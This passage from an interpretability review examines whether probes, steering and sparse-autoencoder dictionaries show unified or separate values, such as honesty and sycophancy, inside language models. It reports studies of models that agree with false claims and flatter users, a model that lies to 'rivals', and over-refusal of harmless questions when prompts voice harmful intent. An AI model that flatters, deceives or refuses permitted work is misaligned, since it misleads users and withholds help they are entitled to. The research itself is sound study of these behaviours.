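Gemma seems to have a largely unified representation of sycophancy on facts and on opinions, while Llama's representations of the two are mostly separate. The pooled probe works well in both models, so it would not have revealed this difference. The separation also affected steering in Llama. Baez and colleagues could reduce sycophancy to 11% on facts and 14% on opinions with one combined vector, and to 9% and 7% with separate vectors, before the answers deteriorated too much.

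In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied attention heads, which move information between tokens, in twelve models. The heads most important for sycophancy about facts typically overlapped by about two thirds with those most important for judging whether a statement is false. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but left factual accuracy almost unchanged.

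Agreement on matters of opinion relied on some of the same heads, but its direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction for factual correctness, with an absolute cosine below 0.14 in every model tested. Pandey concludes that whether two behaviours share components is independent of whether they share directions. In the dictionaries, only 21 to 41 of the 100 latents most relevant to sycophancy were also among the top 100 for false statements. The same two behaviours can therefore look mostly shared when researchers count heads and mostly separate when they count latents.

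The near-perpendicular directions match the result of Baez and colleagues for Llama but not for Gemma. Pandey did not test Gemma 3 12B and measured activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had answered. Baez and colleagues measured them after the answer, when they could include a general signal that the model had given in. Timing cannot fully explain the mismatch, because Llama's directions differed from one another even after the answer.

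In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divided sycophancy by apparent motive into warmth, desire for approval and avoidance of conflict. They prompted Gemma 2 9B to respond in each of these ways to 948 situations. A classifier given only the answers identified the type 57.8% of the time, while probes on the activations did so perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

A probe can perfectly separate activations that share a trait. In the model with one honesty direction, for example, it can separate honest medical answers from honest legal ones because the contexts differ. The persona prompts may have supplied a similar difference in context here, although probes trained without them still reached 96.7%. After Jain and colleagues subtracted each situation's neutral activation, the three types shared a dominant direction and differed mainly in smaller ones. They also shared most of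 the important attention heads. This looks more like a common core with variations than three unrelated traits.

Much of the disagreement comes from dividing sycophancy in different ways. Flattery and agreement with false claims are separate in the models Vennemeyer and colleagues tested, while the three motives overlap heavily in Gemma 2 9B. Whether sycophancy about facts is separate from sycophancy about opinions seems to vary between models.

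### Values from training and values from instructions

A model may favour a value such as tradition because of its training or because it was prompted to. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) call the first kind of value intrinsic and the second prompted. They compared the two for ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including benevolence, power and security.

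For each value, one study collected answers to real user queries, with and without a prompt to prioritise the value. Within each set, it subtracted the average activation of answers that did not express the value from the average of those that did. The answers without the prompt gave an intrinsic direction for the value, and those with the prompt gave a prompted direction. The two directions for the same value had a positive cosine, and both could steer the model towards it.

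To see what each direction contributes alone, Han and colleagues removed the part that it shares with the other. In Qwen2.5 7B, steering in English changed the average scores for the ten values as follows:

| Direction added | Questionnaire (six-point scale) | Free-form answers (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 | +1.03 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.12 |
| Intrinsic, without the shared part | +0.23 | +0.57 |
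| Prompted, without the shared part | +1.31 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the intrinsic direction lost most of its effect without the shared part, while the prompted direction kept about half. In free-form answers, both kept about half. How much the shared and separate parts each contribute therefore depends on how researchers measure the value.

Han and colleagues also computed a shared axis for each value, which captures what its prompted and intrinsic directions have in common. Such an axis exists for any two vectors, so finding one proves little. For example, two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.1 between them would each have a cosine of 0.74 with their shared axis. The relationships among the ten axes are better evidence. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The shared axes roughly reproduced this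 circle, while the differences between prompted and intrinsic directions did not.

Subtracting the intrinsic direction from the prompted one gave similar vectors for all ten values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. Han and colleagues interpret the common component as a tendency to follow instructions. Steering with this component also made the model follow instructions about grammatical gender in translations more reliably, a task that has little to do with values. Someone who found separate directions for prompted and intrinsic benevolence might count them as two values, although much of the difference between them is general instruction-following.

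### Directions that the model may not use

Gilg and colleagues' probe for Qwen 3.5 122B predicted preferences even more accurately than their probe for Gemma, with a correlation of 0.95. But steering along the Qwen probe's direction changed the chance of choosing a task by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. The Qwen test used just ten pairs of tasks, and the model sends each token through only some of its components, which can weaken this kind of steering.

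*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar gap for truth. A probe trained on a mixture of contexts, with allies and with rivals, recovered the truth perfectly. But when small amounts of the probe's direction were added to one of the models, it did not answer rivals truthfully in any of 1,000 trials at each strength. That model never told rivals the truth without steering either, so the experiment could detect only an increase in truthfulness.

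Steering can also succeed with a direction the model does not need. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from Gemma's activations, 98% to 99% of its choices stayed the same, and removing random directions disturbed its choices more. The model probably spreads the information over several directions, so it can still choose when one is missing. Jain and colleagues found the same asymmetry for sycophancy. Adding the main directions for approval-seeking to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the behavioural shift, but removing them from a sycophantic run had little effect.

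Combining a probe with a dictionary can help identify what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a method that ranks latents by how closely they align with a probe and by how strongly the model's output responds to them. Ablating latents that ranked highly on both changed the model's output far more often than ablating the same number that ranked highly only on alignment with the probe. To study honesty, researchers could train one probe on several contexts and repeat the ablation in each. If the same latents affected honest answers in medicine, law and coding, that would be evidence of a shared value that the model uses. Finding different latents in each context would not rule out a shared value, since a large dictionary could have split one shared direction into several latents.

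## Whether the number of values depends on dictionary size

The number of latents for a value changes with dictionary size, but researchers disagree about what this means for the number of values. Leask and colleagues call the choice of size subjective, which suggests that a count makes sense only relative to a dictionary chosen for a purpose. Dorrell's theory suggests that the count depends on the dictionary even though the model itself does not, and that a single feature may underlie many latents. Peng and colleagues argue that a model has a right level of detail, or grain, which is determined by something other than dictionary size.

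### Choosing a size to suit the task

Leask and colleagues used stitching experiments to show that small dictionaries leave out information, and meta-SAEs to show that the latents of large ones can often be broken down into simpler parts. If both findings hold, no dictionary size gives a definitive list of features. They therefore advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever works best for the task.

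This is good advice when researchers can measure success. A company monitoring a medical chatbot may catch most false statements with a narrow latent for medical honesty, while one monitoring a general assistant may do better with a broad latent. They can use different dictionaries without contradicting each other, and neither needs to know how many honesty values the model has.

Counting a model's values is a different task, because nobody has the correct answer to score a dictionary against. Choosing a size for practical reasons also doesn't settle how many values the model has. For instance, whether a deception detector works on a new persona depends on the model, not on the developer's preferred dictionary.

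Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They acknowledge that their methods neither find such units nor identify the right dictionary size for a task, and that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries. Their results are good evidence against reading a list of values off any one dictionary, but weaker evidence that the model has no such list.

### One model behind several counts

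In the earlier honesty example, a dictionary splits a single honesty direction into several latents because the training objective rewards splitting. If large dictionaries nearly always split directions this way, we can learn very little about the model from finding several honesty latents.

Suppose a researcher thinks a model is equally likely to have one shared honesty value or several separate ones. She thinks the probability that a large dictionary has several honesty latents is 95% if the value is shared and 100% if the values are separate. Finding several latents then raises her probability of separate values from 50% to only 51%.

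For the same reason, splitting is not evidence for a shared value. An objective can split a shared feature, but three unrelated values would produce the same list of latents. Dorrell also leaves open whether networks represent information as sums of sparse directions. If they do not, it is unclear what a single feature behind the latents would be.

The calculation also depends on how often a shared value would stay in one latent. With an L1 penalty and unlimited latents, the ray result implies that a shared value would almost always be split. But if a better dictionary split shared values only 40% of the time, finding several latents would raise the probability of separate values from 50% to 71%. Whether splitting is real evidence of separate values therefore depends on whether such a dictionary is possible.

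### A fixed set of features

Peng and colleagues consider a model with *M* features, where each activation is a sum of at most *K* of them. They assume that every combination of *K* features occurs, with strengths that vary freely, and that the features' directions do not overlap too much. Under these conditions, they prove that no well-behaved dictionary can rebuild every activation exactly with fewer than *K* active latents, and that one with fewer than *M* latents must sometimes use at least 2*K*. They also prove that if a dictionary has exactly *M* latents and uses at most *K* at a time, it can rebuild every activation exactly only if its latents are the true features.

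The six-latent honesty dictionary needs one active latent where the true features need two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because honesty always has the same strength in that example. If the strength varied, the activations of honest medical texts would spread across part of a plane, and a single latent can cover only one line in that plane.

Variation in strength therefore has opposite effects in the two theories. It causes endless splitting when the number of latents is unlimited and there is an L1 penalty, because every new proportion of honesty to medicine gets its own latent. But it rules out the split solution when a limited dictionary must reconstruct its inputs exactly.

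These conditions are hard to meet for values. Few texts are medical advice, legal advice and computer code at once, so many combinations of contexts never occur. Real dictionaries also have some reconstruction error. Another theorem covers approximate reconstruction, but it requires researchers to set the number of active latents correctly and guarantees recovery of only the more common features.

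One experiment suggests that the number of latents allowed to be active per input matters as much as dictionary size. In dictionaries for one of Google's Gemini embedding models, Peng and colleagues tracked the latent for inputs that begin with "a". It was active on 96% of inputs beginning with "ab" in a dictionary of 512 latents, 24% in one of 2,048 and 95% in one of 131,072. But the largest dictionary allowed 128 active latents per input, while the two smaller ones allowed 32. When Peng and colleagues raised the smaller dictionaries' limit to 128, the drop at 2,048 latents disappeared.

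The separate latents for two-letter beginnings also became less alike. The median cosine between their decoder directions fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of about 32,000 latents to 0.008 in the largest. We would expect this if the narrow latents no longer have to encode the general feature because it has its own latent.

Nobody knows the right number of active latents for values, so this theory does not yet give a count of values. A criterion for how finely to divide them would have to come from somewhere else, such as description length, the geometry of the latents or their role in the model.

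### The shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a dictionary as a code for sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. Among dictionaries with an acceptable reconstruction error, the best is the one that needs the fewest bits. The cost for one token is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where $L_0$ is the number of active latents, $B$ is the number of bits for each one's strength, and $\log_2 D$ is the number of bits needed to pick out one latent from a dictionary of size $D$. A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active latents, but each costs more to identify. For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active and 7 bits for each strength, the cost is 1,405 bits. Sending the raw activation takes 5,376.

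This criterion can say when splitting is worthwhile. Suppose honesty and medicine have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, and occur together with probability $p_{AB}$. An unsplit dictionary has one latent for each. A split one has three latents that are never active together: honesty outside medicine, medicine without honesty, and medical honesty. If every latent is simply on or off, the average costs are

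$$\text{unsplit: } H(p_A) + H(p_B)$$

$$\text{split: } H(p_{AB}) + H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB})$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to say whether something with probability $p$ has occurred. If honesty and medicine each occur in 10% of texts and are independent, they occur together in 1%. The unsplit dictionary then costs 0.938 bits and the split one 0.954, so splitting does not pay. If they occur together in 3% of texts, the split dictionary costs only 0.926 bits. The boundary is at about 2.5%, a correlation of roughly 0.16. A penalty on the number of active latents would favour splitting in both cases.

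The boundary gives a clear rule, but the rule describes the dictionary's training text rather than the model. The model could have the same honesty direction on both sides of the boundary. Adding medical textbooks to the training text could make splitting worthwhile without any change in the model.

The result also depends on the code. Suppose honesty occurs in 10% of texts, and 3% of texts admit a mistake, which always involves honesty. The formulas of Ayonrinde and colleagues give these costs:

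| Code | What the sender transmits | Bits per text | General honesty latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, with overlap | honesty; admitting a mistake | 0.663 | yes |
| Flat, without overlap | other honesty; admitting a mistake | 0.560 | no |
| Hierarchical | honesty; if present, whether it involves admitting a mistake | 0.557 | yes |

The shortest description has a general honesty latent with a hierarchical code but not with a flat one. The two differ by only 0.003 bits, and the activations don't determine which code to use. Ayonrinde and colleagues prefer the hierarchical code when features form a hierarchy, but whether they do is part of what researchers studying values are trying to find out.

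Whether a larger dictionary shortens the description also depends on how precisely each latent's strength is recorded. By the formula for bits per token, doubling a dictionary of 65,536 latents saves bits only if it cuts the number of active latents by more than 4.2% when each strength takes 7 bits, or 5% when it takes 3 bits. The researcher also chooses how much reconstruction error to accept, and accepting more may make it possible to leave out narrow latents.

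The criterion gave sensible results on images of handwritten digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared dictionaries with the same reconstruction error and found that the one giving the shortest description had latents for pen strokes. Larger dictionaries had latents resembling whole digits, and smaller ones had latents for small fragments. Similar tests on a language model's values would be harder to judge, because values have no equivalent of a pen stroke that everyone would recognise.

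The best choice of unit can also depend on dictionary size. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies the description-length criterion to the vision model DINOv3, using dictionaries whose entries are blocks of several dimensions instead of single directions. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, and the best block size fell as the dictionary grew.

### What the children share

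A more direct approach is to remove the context from each narrow latent, as in the honesty example, and count the distinct directions that remain. There will be one if the latents share a value and three if they represent three unrelated values. Unlike finding the shortest description, this method measures the model's own geometry.

It works less well when a child feature occurs only with its parent. Let $v$ be the direction for honesty and $c_i$ the specific part of a child, such as admitting a mistake or disclosing a conflict of interest. Peng and colleagues point out that a dictionary can rebuild the same activation in many ways:

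$$v + c_i = (1 + \lambda)\,v + (c_i - \lambda v)$$

Here the parent latent has strength $1 + \lambda$, and the child latent has the direction $c_i - \lambda v$. Every positive λ gives the same reconstruction, with two active latents. If the specific parts are at right angles, the cosine between two child directions is 0 when λ is 0, and 0.5 when λ is 1. The medical and legal honesty latents in the earlier example also had a cosine of 0.5, but that was because they contained the honesty direction, whereas these two subtract it. Researchers therefore need to check the sign of the shared part and whether a parent latent is active at the same time.

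The shared part may also have several dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* tests dictionaries made of groups of latents on artificial features with known dimensions. Capturing one 16-dimensional feature took 1.2 groups on average when each group had 16 dimensions, and 2.1 when each had eight. The dictionaries found the right subspace, but the number of groups used to capture it depended on how many dimensions each group had.

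Researchers must also decide what counts as context. Medicine clearly does, but tact could be either a setting in which honesty takes a different form or a value that competes with honesty. Removing tact from the latents could make two values look like one, and leaving it in could make one value look like two.

The largest shared component is not always the one that most affects behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) on the vectors for individual concepts in a language model. A component with only 6% to 7% of a vector's variance had most of the effect on behaviour. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced this component with the one from a second concept's vector, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest of the vector. Two honesty latents could therefore share most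 of their length but differ in the small part that affects the answer.

### How the model uses them

The remaining option is to count values by their causal role. If changing one direction makes answers more or less honest in every context, and later layers respond in the same way to each of the narrow latents, there is a good case for counting those latents as one value.

Training a dictionary to preserve the model's later computation can greatly reduce the count. In work by Braun and colleagues (2024) that Shi and colleagues review, an ordinary dictionary had 593 latents for a single direction that had no effect on the model after the first token of a text. A dictionary trained to preserve later computation had two. But dictionaries trained only for that purpose learned different latents when the random seed changed, so this training does not guarantee a stable list.

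One latent can also have a wide effect. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the prompts expressed harmful intent. Steering against a single refusal latent raised it to 93%. The latent therefore influences refusal across those questions, but the experimenters did not report a broad test of other behaviour.

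Testing whether later layers respond alike requires looking inside the model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, do this for attention heads, which use vectors called queries and keys to decide which tokens to take information from. They calculate a latent's contribution to the query of head $h$ in the next layer as

$$q_i^{(h)} = \text{Norm}(d_i)\,W_Q^{(h)}$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, Norm is the model's usual rescaling and $W_Q^{(h)}$ is the head's query matrix. A similar formula gives the contribution to the key. Liu and Deng used these formulas to predict which latents would strongly affect attention in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and checked the predictions by ablation. For queries, the median effect was 43 to 2,161 times that of comparable latents, depending on the layer and model. For keys, it was 9 to 37 times.

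Liu and Deng did not compare the pieces of a split latent, but their method could be used to do so. It might give different answers for different heads. Suppose one head passes on the honesty direction at full strength and the context directions at a tenth of theirs, while a second head does the opposite. If the directions stay at right angles, the medical and legal honesty latents have a cosine of 0.99 in the first head's queries and 0.01 in the second's. The two latents would then be nearly identical in one part of the model's computation and distinct in another.

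The texts that activate a latent are a poor guide to these differences. Two latents can be active on the same prompt but connect to entirely different latents downstream, so that only one affects the output, according to an update in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Shi and colleagues report a test in which a language model had to pick the latent that steered a prompt from a group of three to five similar latents. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when it saw only texts that activate each latent. Adding the tokens that each latent makes more likely improved the score only to 0.446, while adding the downstream latents instead improved it to 0.381.

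Causal tests also have limits. As the preference probe results showed, a direction can steer a model without being necessary for its behavior, and one that predicts the model's choices well may have little effect on them. Causal effects also vary in size. If removing a shared direction lowers honesty by 40 percentage points in medicine, 15 in law and 3 in coding, any cutoff between one value and several would be arbitrary.

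### Human values on a continuum

Psychologists face a similar problem with human values. They divide the circle in Schwartz's theory into four, ten or nineteen values. For example, the ten-value version has one value for security, while the nineteen-value version separates personal from societal security. A psychologist who uses ten values and one who uses nineteen do not disagree about how many values people have.

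The theory can still be wrong, because it predicts which values go together and which conflict, and those predictions apply at every level of detail. The equivalent for a language model would be to report how value directions relate to one another and to treat the number of divisions as a choice. In one example of this approach, Han and colleagues found that shared axes for ten values roughly reproduced Schwartz's circle.

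Shi and colleagues review evidence that language models represent days and months on circles, and that dictionaries often cover a curved representation with many latents, each active on one stretch of it. A dictionary might also divide such a circle in several ways at once. In one study of Llama 3.1 8B, most of the dictionaries represented years with some latents for the decade and others for the last digit. If a model's values also lie on a curve, the number of latents may reflect how finely the dictionary divides that curve.

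The circle can be divided into broad values without the narrow ones forming a strict tree. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, trained classifiers to find the nineteen values in 74,000 English sentences. Some classifiers first chose a broad category and then considered only the values within it. This did not reliably improve the results, since a classifier that misses the category also misses every value inside it. A hierarchical dictionary could have the same problem if it allows a child latent to be active only when its parent is.

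The comparison with people supports treating the number of values as relative, but it cannot settle whether a model's values are unified. Schwartz's circle describes which priorities tend to go together, but it does not show whether a person uses the same mental process for honesty at work and at home. Yeste and Rosso studied values expressed in sentences rather than values inside a model.

### What different findings allow one to conclude

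Most findings about value latents have one explanation in terms of the model and another in terms of the dictionary. Further tests can often distinguish them:

| Finding | If it reflects the model | If it reflects the dictionary | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent in a small dictionary | a shared value | hedging has merged things that occur together | use texts in which those things come apart |
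| Many latents in a large dictionary | separate values | splitting of a shared value | remove the contexts, compare what remains, then remove the shared part and measure behaviour in each context |
| A general latent is silent in one context | the value is absent there | another latent has absorbed it | find the general direction in the active latents, remove it and measure behaviour |
| Fewer latents later in training | values have unified | the dictionary fits the later model worse | train a new dictionary on the later model and test transfer between contexts |

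A latent in a small dictionary can cover things that have little in common. In a dictionary of about 4,000 latents, Peng and colleagues found one that was active on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. Their largest dictionary had separate latents for these. To check whether a latent for honesty also covers kindness, researchers could test it on comforting lies and harsh truths. If it is active on both, it probably mixes honesty with kindness. If it is active only on the truths, it could still be a blend of separate honesty values, so they would need to test it in several contexts.

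The test proposed for the three sarcasm latents also applies to a large dictionary. If removing the shared direction reduces honesty in medicine, law and coding, while removing each specific part reduces it only in that part's context, the model has both a general value and narrower versions of it. If removing the shared direction has no effect anywhere, the result is inconclusive, because the model may have a backup mechanism.

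Poor training, like absence and absorption, can cause a latent to be silent. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Bal (2026) with 22 artificial features that each closely matched a decoder direction. Two of the matching latents in a well-trained dictionary were never active when their feature was present, compared with as many as 17 in a deliberately worsened one. A latent can therefore fail to detect a value even when its direction matches well, so researchers should check its activity on texts where they know the value is present.

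When researchers apply one dictionary to several versions of a model, they may count fewer active latents later in training. Suppose a latent activates only when its input exceeds 0.5, and the honesty direction has turned during training until its cosine with the latent's direction is 0.3. An honest text that once gave an input of 1 now gives 0.3, so the latent stays inactive. If this happens to four of five honesty latents, the count falls from five to one, even though nothing in the model has merged.

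A rise in reconstruction error or violations of Dorrell's conditions would be signs that a dictionary no longer suits its data. A new dictionary with the same size and number of active latents would give a fairer comparison, but a lower count in it could still come from changes in which features it splits. Unification would have better support if a probe trained on honesty in one context, and steering along that probe's direction, worked increasingly well in other contexts as the model is trained further.

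### What a sound report states

A claim about the number or unity of a model's values needs results from several dictionary sizes and random seeds. Testing three sizes, three seeds and two limits on the number of active latents would mean training 18 dictionaries. That takes a lot of compute for a large model, but researchers can start with public dictionaries of different sizes. They should report the range of counts, the reconstruction errors, and how they decided which latents belonged to the value. If individual latents change between seeds, researchers should also check whether the subspace spanned by those latents stays the same.

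The report should then describe the geometry of the narrow latents, including the cosines between them before and after removing context. It should also include how the researchers defined context and whether a general latent is active at the same time as the narrow ones. Random groups of latents from the same dictionary provide a baseline. For probes, the cosines should account for how much activations vary in each direction.

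A report of how many values a model has should also state what kind of claim the evidence supports. Shi and colleagues rank such claims in six levels: (1) activations contain some information about a feature, (2) a certain kind of decoder can read it accurately, (3) researchers have found its direction, (4) the reconstruction can replace the activation without changing behaviour, (5) an intervention changes behaviour in the way claimed, and (6) the explanation predicts new results. A probe that works in five contexts reaches the second level at most. Interventions are needed to show that the model *uses* one honesty value in all five.

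Those interventions should include contexts that were not used to choose the latents or directions. Suppose researchers test 100 irrelevant latents in medical conversations, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to affect honesty by accident. About five will pass. If the accidents are independent, each of those five has a 1 in 400 chance of also passing in both law and finance. If a direction chosen using medicine and coding also changes honesty in law and finance more than random directions of the same length do, it is much better evidence of a shared value than a direction chosen using all four.
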